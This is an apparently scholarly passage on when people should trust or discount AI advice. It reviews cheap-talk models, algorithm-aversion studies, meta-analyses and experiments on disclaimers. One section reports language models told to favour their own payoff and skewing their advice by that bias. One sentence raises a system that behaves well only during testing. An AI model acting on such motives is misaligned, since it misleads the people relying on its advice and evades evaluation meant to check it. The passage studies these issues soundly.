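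So far the clinician has known how accurate the AI is, but users of a new system often don't. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) considers a person who has no idea how a piece of information relates to the truth and wants to make the worst possible result as good as she can. She may do best to ignore the information. If the AI could be wrong every time, following it guarantees nothing, while ignoring it gives the clinician her usual 700. But this reason to ignore the AI disappears once she can rule out an accuracy below 70%.

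Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a less extreme case. A person is estimating a quantity and is sure that the AI's estimates track the truth to some degree, but doesn't know how closely. If their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she can always give the AI a small weight that is guaranteed to improve her accuracy on average. If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when:

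largest possible covariance of the errors < smallest possible covariance of the AI's estimate with the truth × share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise

The more accurate she is, the smaller that last term is and the harder the condition is to meet. But if she knew the AI's quality, any information it added to her own would help. Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social science questions and found that the errors were positively correlated. Asking the model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. An expert may therefore have good reason to ignore an untested AI on a new kind of question, at least until someone has measured how well it does.

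### Advisers with their own aims

An adviser with a stake in the decision will choose what to say based on how the listener is likely to react. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. Suppose a customer needs between £0 and £100,000 of insurance cover, with every amount equally likely, and only the adviser knows how much. She wants to buy exactly what she needs, and he wants her to buy £12,000 more than that. If she believed his figures, he would overstate her needs by £12,000. If she subtracted £12,000 from his figures, he would overstate her needs by £24,000. When both of them anticipate this, no exact figure he gives can be credible.

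A vaguer statement can be. The model has an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, where the adviser says only whether she needs more or less than £26,000. She then buys the middle of the range, which is £63,000 or £13,000. If she needs exactly £26,000, he would like her to buy £38,000, which is equally far from both, so he has nothing to gain by naming the wrong range. A larger bias leaves fewer ranges. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the formula for the greatest possible number:

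number of ranges = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up

Here *b* is the bias as a share of the scale. A bias of 0.01 allows seven ranges and a bias of 0.12 allows two. At 0.25 or above there is only one range, so the advice conveys no information.

The model also always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the adviser's statements have nothing to do with the customer's needs and she ignores them. She is right to ignore them because they contain no information, and he has no reason to make them informative because she isn't listening. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that nothing better than babbling is possible when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. This is also true of some advisers who want the same decision whatever the facts, such as a salesperson who always wants a sale.

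Ignoring an adviser wastes information when his interests partly coincide with the listener's. A customer who ignores the adviser does best to buy £50,000 of cover, and her typical (root-mean-square) error is about £29,000. Using the two ranges reduces it to about £19,000. If she could hand him the decision, it would be only £12,000. A known bias therefore justifies ignoring an adviser only if it is large compared with the listener's own uncertainty.

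Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the adviser's position, telling each one the true value, its bias and how its payoff worked. The models mostly reported the truth plus their bias, rather than becoming vague as the theory predicts. At the smallest bias, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. A reader can recover the truth by subtracting the bias, but will take on the bias if they don't know what it is. This openness may not last, because the reasoning models can be strategically vague when prompted. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory predicted, they named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages.

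A person can lose out by trusting a biased adviser or by distrusting an honest one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who takes advice to be honest but imprecise and gives it a fixed weight. An adviser who knows that weight can bring about any decision it likes, as in the 733 km example. The adviser loses this complete control if the person might or might not consult a second AI that disagrees, because no single exaggeration works in both cases. In the insurance example, however, if the adviser had no bias, the customer could use his advice to buy exactly the right cover, whereas ignoring him would return her to a typical error of £29,000.

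### When a rare disaster outweighs accuracy

Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that a right answer is worth 1 and an ordinary wrong one 0, but that following the AI also brings a small chance of disaster. The AI's advantage over the clinician is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15 per case, so refusal pays when:

chance of disaster per case × cost of disaster > 0.15

If the chance of a disaster is one in 10,000, a person is better off ignoring the advice when a disaster would do more harm than 1,500 right answers would do good. A disaster that bad is easy to imagine with a system that sets drug doses, but hard to imagine with one that suggests wording for letters.

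The relevant risk of disaster is the one the AI adds, because people cause disasters too. If the clinician alone would cause one disaster in every 20,000 cases, refusal only halves the risk, and the threshold doubles to 3,000. If she would cause more disasters than the AI, refusal makes things worse on both counts.

Refusal should also be compared with more selective precautions. Suppose that disasters happen only when the AI is wrong and the clinician is right, and that she catches nine in ten of these errors by checking disagreements. The chance of disaster falls to one in 100,000, and her advantage over working alone rises to 0.219 right answers per case. Refusal is then better only if a disaster is worse than losing 21,900 right answers. Alternatively, if all the danger lies in 50 cases that she can recognise in advance, she can refuse the AI's help with those and follow it on the rest.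 She then loses 7.5 right answers on average, compared with 150 if she refuses its help on every case.

Ordinary accuracy tests provide little evidence about rare disasters. After 1,000 cases without one, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, refusing the advice would be the better choice whenever the harm from a disaster was above 50. It takes about 30,000 cases without a disaster to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, and even that would not protect against a system that behaved well only during testing. Blanket distrust is most defensible where a disaster would be very harmful, the evidence is thin, and nobody can tell the dangerous cases from the safe ones.

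### Why the answer changes with the task

If a specialist is right 95% of the time, always following the AI that helped the clinician would reduce her correct answers from 950 to 850. She could still benefit from reviewing the cases where she and the AI disagree. If their errors are independent, there would be 185 such cases, and settling 90% of them correctly would bring her total to 974.

Whether to ignore advice depends on the accuracy of both parties, the overlap in their errors, the ease and reliability of checking, the adviser's aims, and any added risk of disaster. Few of these are properties of the AI alone. A voter unsure of a registration deadline can check it easily and with almost no chance of error. A clinician with no senior colleague to ask may settle fewer than 71% of her disagreements with an AI correctly. If so, and if the AI is right more often than she is, her checks would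 do more harm than good. A forecaster can't check until the event happens, and has to rely on how the AI did on similar questions. The same chatbot may have a commercial stake in which product a user buys but no stake in a medical question.

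## Do people already give AI advice too little weight?

A rule of distrusting AI is most likely to help people who would otherwise give its advice too much weight. Psychologists have measured how much weight people give to advice from algorithms, and their results seem to conflict. Some experiments found algorithm aversion, where people prefer human judgment even though an algorithm does better. Others found algorithm appreciation, where people give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person. The experiments that established both findings predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and their algorithms produced a number without any supporting argument.

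### People turn away from algorithms they have seen err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five experiments. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and used application data, such as test scores and interview ratings, to forecast how well past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model could also forecast this from the same data. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

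Relying on the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better than the human. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference wasn't significant in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison.

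In another experiment, the model had a larger advantage over people, but seeing it perform still made them less likely to choose it. The 1,036 participants estimated where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model was off by about 4 ranks on average and the participants by about 8.

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. In their admissions experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people with no experience of the task and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

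Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because people had expected too much of it. In the airline experiment, participants with no experience expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and participants got 2. Those who had watched the model expected it to get 15, and those who had made their own forecasts expected to get 8. Both expectations fell by about half on this measure, so people seem to have learned as much from their own mistakes as from the model's.

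These beliefs don't fully explain what people chose. Among participants in the airline experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. Seeing its errors put off some of this group, but most still chose it. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

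### A small amount of control restores use

Participants in these experiments had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) relaxed that condition. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had scored on a standardised maths test, and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it. Those with the option to adjust also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

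A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles moved them by 1.3 on average. Even the full 2 percentiles can do little to correct a model that is typically off by 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast but cared little how much. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again after they learned how their forecasts had turned out.

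This preference may not be specific to machines. In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them. Part of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be reluctance to hand over a decision completely. If so, some people who refuse an AI system would accept one that let them make the final decision.

### When people prefer the algorithm

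Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured weight of advice instead of all-or-nothing choices. They gave every participant in an experiment the same advice, which was an average of many people's estimates. This let them describe it truthfully either as the work of an algorithm or as the view of other people. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. The label alone changed how far they moved, and the same happened with two less objective tasks:

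| Task | Weight given to "algorithm" | Weight given to "other people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting a song's chart position | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Researchers in the field did not expect this. Logg and colleagues showed 119 of them the materials for the attraction experiment and offered a chance at $100 for accurate predictions. On average, these researchers predicted that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants had given it about 0.11 less.

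Preferring an algorithm to a person doesn't mean giving it enough weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues said that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight for the average of *n* other people's estimates is:

best weight = *n* / (*n* + 1)

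The best weight is 0.5 for advice from one person and 0.997 for advice from 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They appreciated the algorithm in that they moved further towards its advice. But the weight they gave it was 0.66 below the best weight, compared with 0.26 below for the person's advice.

Experts discounted advice even more than the public did. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked on national security for the US government. Both groups guessed a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events, including whether the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to advice labelled as other people's. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice was labelled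 as an algorithm's, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Their own knowledge did not make up for the advice they discounted, though experts can be right to discount an adviser who knows less than they do.

This result calls for some caution because it rests on three forecasts, and the difference between the groups' responses to the label only just reached statistical significance. The advice on one of the three questions was also badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. The professionals did not show a particular dislike of algorithms, since they discounted advice by nearly the same amount whether or not it came from a human.

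### Why the two sets of findings are compatible

Logg and colleagues reran the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion*, using only the version in which nobody had seen the model perform. In one group, 66% of participants chose the model's estimate over their own, and in another, 88% chose it over another participant's. People in the original experiments who hadn't seen the model perform had also either preferred it or been indifferent. The aversion appeared after people saw the model make errors.

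In their comparison, participants were about equally confident in the model whether the alternative was their own estimate or a stranger's, but they were more confident in their own estimate than in the stranger's. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment, which would make people discount good human advice too. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that participants chose the model more often when the alternative was another person's judgment than when it was their own.

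Seeing an algorithm's record doesn't always turn people against it. In five experiments by You, Yang and Li (2022), reported in *Algorithmic versus Human Advice*, people mostly followed an algorithm's advice more than identical human advice. The size of the difference depended on whether and how the researchers presented the adviser's past performance. Watching 15 forecasts miss one after another may leave a different impression from reading a summary of their accuracy.

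The task matters as well. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied on friends over recommendation software for books, films and jokes, and followed advice to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Neither preference is necessarily under-reliance. Preferring a friend's taste in jokes isn't obviously a mistake, because there is no correct answer, and a doctor may know things that the computer does not.

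### What the meta-analyses add

Several teams have pooled the results of these experiments in meta-analyses. They usually express each result as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. A negative *d* here means people responded less favourably to AI than to a human. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covers two decades of experiments on consumers. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines when people favour AI and when they favour humans. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) ask which features of an AI system make people accept it.

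| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 effect sizes, 76,142 people | Average *d* of −0.21, approaching zero in the most recent years |
| Qin and colleagues | 442 effect sizes, 82,078 people | *d* of 0.27 where AI seems more capable and personal treatment unnecessary, −0.50 elsewhere |
| Li and colleagues | 287 effect sizes, over 119,000 people | Small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI |

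An average *d* of −0.21 is a slight preference for humans over AI. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 44% of the time. The figure is 36% for a *d* of −0.50 and 58% for a *d* of 0.27. The three teams searched much the same literature, so they probably counted many of the same experiments, and their agreement is weaker evidence than you would expect from the numbers of participants.

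Responses to AI also differ widely between settings, which the averages don't show. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots and other embodied AI, and more resistance in transport and public safety than in business and management. Qin and colleagues explain such differences by proposing that people favour AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision doesn't call for attention to them as individuals. Otherwise, they favour the human. On this account, a patient could accept that software reads scans better than a radiologist and still want a doctor to choose the treatment. People who respond this way distinguish between uses of AI, but they judge by how capable it seems, which may not match how capable it is.

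People may also judge AI advice differently when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject it. Bystanders showed no significant preference between AI and human content, while decision-makers preferred human advice. That preference was weaker when the decision felt remote or had little personal relevance. Qin and colleagues similarly found that appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Surveys that ask people to rate AI output may therefore understate their reluctance to use it. However, Zehnle and colleagues found that the effects shrank as the studies came closer to real life.

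This reluctance can be reduced. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm, such as telling them how many others had found it useful, worked best, with an average effect of 0.55. But a popular system isn't necessarily accurate, so telling people that others found it useful could raise reliance on a bad system as easily as on a good one.

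These averages don't show that people give AI too little weight, because they compare responses to AI with responses to humans and mostly don't account for whether the AI was right. They also combine results for robots, forecasting formulas and chatbots, and much of the evidence predates conversational AI. The decline in aversion over time is consistent with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people followed a language model more often than a human adviser.

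### One weight for good and bad advice

Experiments that measure weight of advice come closer to answering the question, because they allow a comparison with the best weight. Across 346 effect sizes from 129 samples, with 17,296 participants in total, people moved an average of 39% of the way towards the advice. Almost all of the studies date from before 2021, and most weren't about AI. The true average may be lower, because studies that found low weights seem to have been less likely to be published.

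The average conceals how little people distinguished between advisers. They gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers whom the researchers had described as good, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.32 to those described as poor. If two estimates have no systematic bias and their errors are independent, the best weight is:

best weight = own error variance / (own error variance + adviser's error variance)

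Error variance is the average squared error. By this formula, a weight of 0.48 is right for an adviser very slightly less accurate than oneself, but too low for a real expert. A weight of 0.32 is right for an adviser whose typical error is about one and a half times one's own, and too high for anyone worse. So people seem to give too little weight to good advisers and may well give too much to bad ones.

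Suppose a person's typical error is 10 units, and they use one AI system with a typical error of 5 and another with a typical error of 20. They might give both the same weight of 0.4, or decide to be more suspicious and give both 0.2:

| AI's typical error | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at 0.4 | Error at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 8.9 |

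At a weight of 0.4, the person gets less than they could from the good system and nothing from the bad one. The extra suspicion reduces their error with the bad system by 1.1 units but increases it with the good one by 1.8. It would reduce their overall error only if they mostly used bad systems.

People can give advice from language models a similar average weight. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. The researchers then showed each participant either a risky portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, and let them revise their choices. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the gap between the recommendations. It would have been 100% if everyone had adopted the advice. Adding a short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

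This doesn't show that people gave the advice too little weight, because neither portfolio was the correct answer. The advice changed how much risk people took but didn't detectably improve their expected return for that risk. Choi and colleagues ran the experiment in spring 2024 with models that are now old, and people received a single recommendation instead of having a conversation. A current chatbot that could answer objections might therefore have more influence.

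The average of 37% also combined different responses. About a fifth of participants didn't change their portfolios. Of those who did, 95% moved towards the advice, and they covered about half the suggested distance. An average weight of 0.4 could in principle come from people who adopt good advice completely and ignore bad advice, which would be ideal. To find out whether people apply a fixed weight, researchers have to follow the same person across cases where the advice deserves different weights.

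*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) reports such a test. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of a forecasting algorithm, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They should have departed from its prediction when they had such information and followed it when they did not. Instead, they tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weights every time, which the paper calls naive advice-weighting. As a result, they relied on the algorithm too much when their own information was valuable and too little when it was not. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

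Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products, and a shop manager predicts 140 for both. She knows that a festival will add 40 sales of the first product, and the algorithm has no data on the festival. Her figure for the second is only a hunch, and the algorithm is right, so the best forecasts are 140 for the first product and 100 for the second. If she gives the algorithm a weight of 0.5, she forecasts 120 for both and is off by 20 each time. If she distrusts it and lowers the weight to 0.2, she forecasts 132 for both and is off by 8 on the first product and 32 on the second. Whatever weight she uses for both products, the two errors add up to 40.

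She could avoid both errors by starting from the algorithm's figure and adding 40 only where she knows about the festival. Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged people to work this way, which reduced prediction error by 34%. In a separate experiment, showing people which information the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, presumably because they could see what it was missing.

Choi and colleagues describe the weight people give each prediction as responding only weakly to how informative it is. A nearly fixed weight can still be high, since people without feedback in one of Jones and colleagues' experiments usually followed the chatbot regardless of its record. People tend to rely too little on good advice when a forecasting algorithm gives them only numbers, but they may rely far too much on bad advice from a persuasive chatbot. Uniform discounting would lower the weight in both situations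 without helping people tell which advice deserves more weight.

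## Does telling people to be sceptical improve their decisions?

The easiest way to get people to give AI advice less weight is to tell them that it may be wrong, as chatbots do in a standing disclaimer and an employer can do in a memo. A warning might help people see which advice to reject, or it might only make them reject more of everything. Experiments in which nearly all the advice is wrong, like those by Marcoccia and colleagues on film details, can't separate these effects, because people who distrusted all the advice would do about as well as people who could tell good advice from bad.

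### Two ways a warning can work

Signal detection theory describes an observer trying to pick out a signal from noise. For AI advice, the signal is right advice. Suppose every piece of advice strikes a person as more or less plausible, and right advice seems more plausible on average, though the two kinds overlap. She accepts whatever lies above some cut-off. Her sensitivity, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the gap between the average plausibility of right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. Her response criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both can be worked out from how often she accepts each kind of advice:

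*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of right advice accepted) + *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A *d*′ of 0 means she accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A higher *c* means she is stricter with both.

Take a person who accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, and two invented warnings:

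| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Warning that makes her stricter** | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| **Warning that sharpens her judgment** | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |

Both warnings reduce over-reliance from 50% to 31%, but the first makes the user reject 15% more of the correct advice, while the second makes the user accept more of it. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would rate the two warnings equally good.

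The stricter criterion can help or hurt, depending on how good the advice is. If half of the advice is right, she handles 67 of 100 items correctly without a warning and 69 with the first warning. If 90% is right, the first warning lowers her total from 81 to 69. The second warning raises the total in both cases, to 81 and 91 respectively.

The theory also gives the best criterion for a given sensitivity:

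best *c* = (1/*d*′) × ln[(share of advice that is wrong × cost of accepting it) / (share that is right × cost of rejecting it)]

If her *d*′ is 1, the advice is 90% right and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best *c* is −2.2, which means accepting nearly everything. If accepting a wrong item is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best *c* is 0, which is where the first warning leaves her. Making people stricter can therefore be sensible even if they get no better at telling right advice from wrong, provided that errors of over-reliance are harmful or common enough.

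### An instruction to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether such an instruction helps. They ran four experiments with 131 people in total, running each of two tasks once in a laboratory and once online. In one task, participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by colour, proportions and curvature. In the other, they judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were photographs or AI-generated. Everyone first classified 216 images alone. At least a day later, they did so again with advice that the researchers had constructed but presented as coming from an AI. The advice had a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three.

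Before the second session, all participants read that the AI had done very well in a validation test but might make some errors. About half, chosen at random, also read that its errors can be obvious to humans, and that human intuition is a useful guide even when they aren't. This group also read that they should use the AI's classifications but stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on them.

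Peters and Scharlau used *d*′ to measure how well people told the two kinds of image apart, and compared each person's score with and without advice. On average it rose from 0.95 to 1.83. For someone with no leaning towards either answer, that corresponds to going from about 68% correct to 82%. The changes in the two groups were:

| Change in *d*′ after receiving advice | Told to stay sceptical | Not told |
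|---|---|---|
| **All advice** | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| **When the advice was right** | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| **When the advice was wrong** | −0.64 | −0.68 |

The group told to be sceptical gained less from right advice, by 0.13, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. It also lost slightly less to wrong advice, but that difference could easily be zero. The instruction therefore did slight harm and had no reliable benefit.

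The loss of 0.13 in *d*′ was very small, equivalent to little more than one correct answer in 100 at the level of performance people reached with right advice. The overall difference between the groups was close to zero, and the results varied across the four experiments. People given the instruction did better in the laboratory version of the shapes task, tended to do worse in the online version, and did about the same in the picture task. These results suggest that the instruction had very little effect, not that telling people to be sceptical harms them.

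How often people's answers matched the advice supports the same conclusion. The sceptical group's answers matched 85.1% of the right advice and 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 85.9% and 46.0% in the other group. By the formulas above, sensitivity to whether the advice was right was about 1.2 in both groups, and the criterion was −0.45 in the sceptical group and −0.49 in the other.

A stronger instruction might have done more. Participants read it only once, at the start, along with praise for the AI, and little was at stake beyond a bonus for the three best performers. But even a long run of bad advice had no lasting effect on their performance. Their *d*′ fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 or 1.4 during the middle blocks, when the advice was bad, and returned to 2.0 when it improved. Participants also reported less trust and more distrust during those blocks, and neither returned to its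 earlier level afterwards. They apparently went on using the advice much as before, even though they trusted it less.

### Warnings attached to every answer

A reminder that appears with each answer is harder to forget. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared this kind of reminder with two other ways of making people think. The 400 participants answered two logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave a first answer, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a line asking them to verify the information, and a third saw the advice with the words the model was least sure of highlighted. The fourth group saw an argument or calculation without the final answer.

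The researchers made the advice on the law-test questions right half the time. The table below counts only the cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. Its last two columns are calculated from the first two using the formulas above.

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain advice** | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Disclaimer** | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
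| **Highlighted uncertainty** | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Withheld answer** | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

All three interventions reduced over-reliance. Highlighting did so mostly by making people less willing to accept any advice, since they also switched to right advice less often. Withholding the answer partly had this effect and partly helped people tell right advice from wrong. Only the disclaimer led people to follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong. The ratio of those two rates, which Bo and colleagues use to measure appropriate reliance, rose from 1.17 to 1.62.

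That is the best result for a general warning in the experiment, but it isn't strong evidence. The *p*-value was 0.04, and the researchers followed their published plan in not correcting for running many tests. Each row of the table is based on fewer than 200 decisions. The disclaimer also didn't detectably improve the share of questions people got right in the end. Across all four groups, the share of correct answers rose from 36% before advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if people had always picked the better of their own answer and the AI's.

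For the jar estimates, none of the interventions improved appropriate reliance. The disclaimer made people less likely to adopt a harmful estimate outright (21% did so, compared with 32% of those who saw plain advice), but they also adopted fewer helpful ones (39% against 47%, though this difference may be due to chance). Withholding the answer did more harm, reducing the share of cases in which people moved at all towards a helpful estimate from 91% to 67%, perhaps because they had to finish the calculation themselves to find out what the AI was recommending.

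Clearer support for disclaimers comes from Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They showed 419 people 18 answers each to general questions, all written by the model GPT-3.5. Six answers were accurate, six contained a subtle fabrication and six a glaring one. In one set, the subtle version changed "white" to a "pale violet hue" and the glaring version made it neon green. Half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. Everyone rated accuracy from 1 to 5:

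| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate answers** | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| **Subtle fabrications** | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| **Glaring fabrications** | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in false answers but not in accurate ones, which indicates better sensitivity. People recognised 32% of subtle fabrications as inaccurate, up from 25%, and 57% of glaring ones, up from 48%. These effects were small, and people still missed most of the subtle fabrications. The warning also did not make people less willing to "like" or share false answers. Because participants were only rating text and lost nothing by being wrong, the experiment is weaker evidence of how people act than of what they believe.

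A similar warning had no detectable effect on whether medical students changed their diagnoses. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three cases, each designed to fit two diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed their minds in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. They gave the advice an average weight of only 0.15, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that they already thought too little of ChatGPT for a warning to lower its influence further. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the trial also can't show whether students resisted good or bad advice.

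In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students a chatbot tutor for a graded assignment. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them. The first question was too hard for the tutor, and students who revised their answers with its help lost marks on average. Those who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark out of 1, compared with 0.14 for the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They also wrote longer messages to the tutor, possibly because they were explaining their own reasoning. The reminders seem to have protected students from the tutor's bad help, but nobody knows how much they would have reduced the benefit of accurate help.

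These results may be mixed because a warning helps only if people have something to check the advice against. A reader can check the AI's argument against the passage in a law-test question, and most people know something about the colour of familiar things, but someone estimating the number of beans in a jar can't count the ones hidden in the middle. Nahar and colleagues similarly note that motivation can't improve detection without ability or prior knowledge, and that their participants may have been better than most at telling truth from falsehood. This explanation doesn't fully fit Peters and Scharlau's study. Participants could learn the rules of its shapes task, but the instruction seemed to help only in the laboratory, not online.

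### People who were sceptical already

Stronger evidence for scepticism comes from people who were already sceptical. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked the figure correct or incorrect. At least a week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall.

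The sceptics also rejected more figures that were right. That combination suggests they used a stricter criterion, which would have raised their scores on this mix of items. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, and four of those seven suggestions were wrong. With that mix, the person in the first example would go from 65% to 69% correct just by becoming stricter, with no gain in sensitivity. The sceptics may also have had better judgment, but their higher accuracy doesn't establish that. With an AI that was right nine times in ten, the same habits could have made them less accurate than the enthusiasts.

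Peters and Scharlau found a similar pattern. Participants who reported more distrust lost less when the advice was wrong (a correlation of 0.32) and gained less when it was right (−0.26). Perhaps distrust made them rely less on the advice in general. Or people who were good at the task may have needed the advice less and distrusted it more because they noticed its errors.

That possibility is one reason an existing attitude may not work like an instruction. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how careful they were or how much they knew about AI. The link remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but these are crude stand-ins for care and knowledge. A lasting attitude also applies to every item, whereas by the tenth item people may have forgotten a sentence they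 read at the start. And someone who became sceptical by seeing AI make mistakes may have learned what those mistakes look like, which an instruction to be careful doesn't teach.

Beck and colleagues did try to create suspicion by making the first three suggestions all wrong for a random half of participants and all right for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven. Nobody told participants whether the early suggestions were right, so some may not have noticed the errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either.

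How often people caught errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Telling people to review every item doesn't teach them those rules. It may also lead them to avoid the extra work. Participants marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to type in the correct figure each time.

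### Warnings about false news

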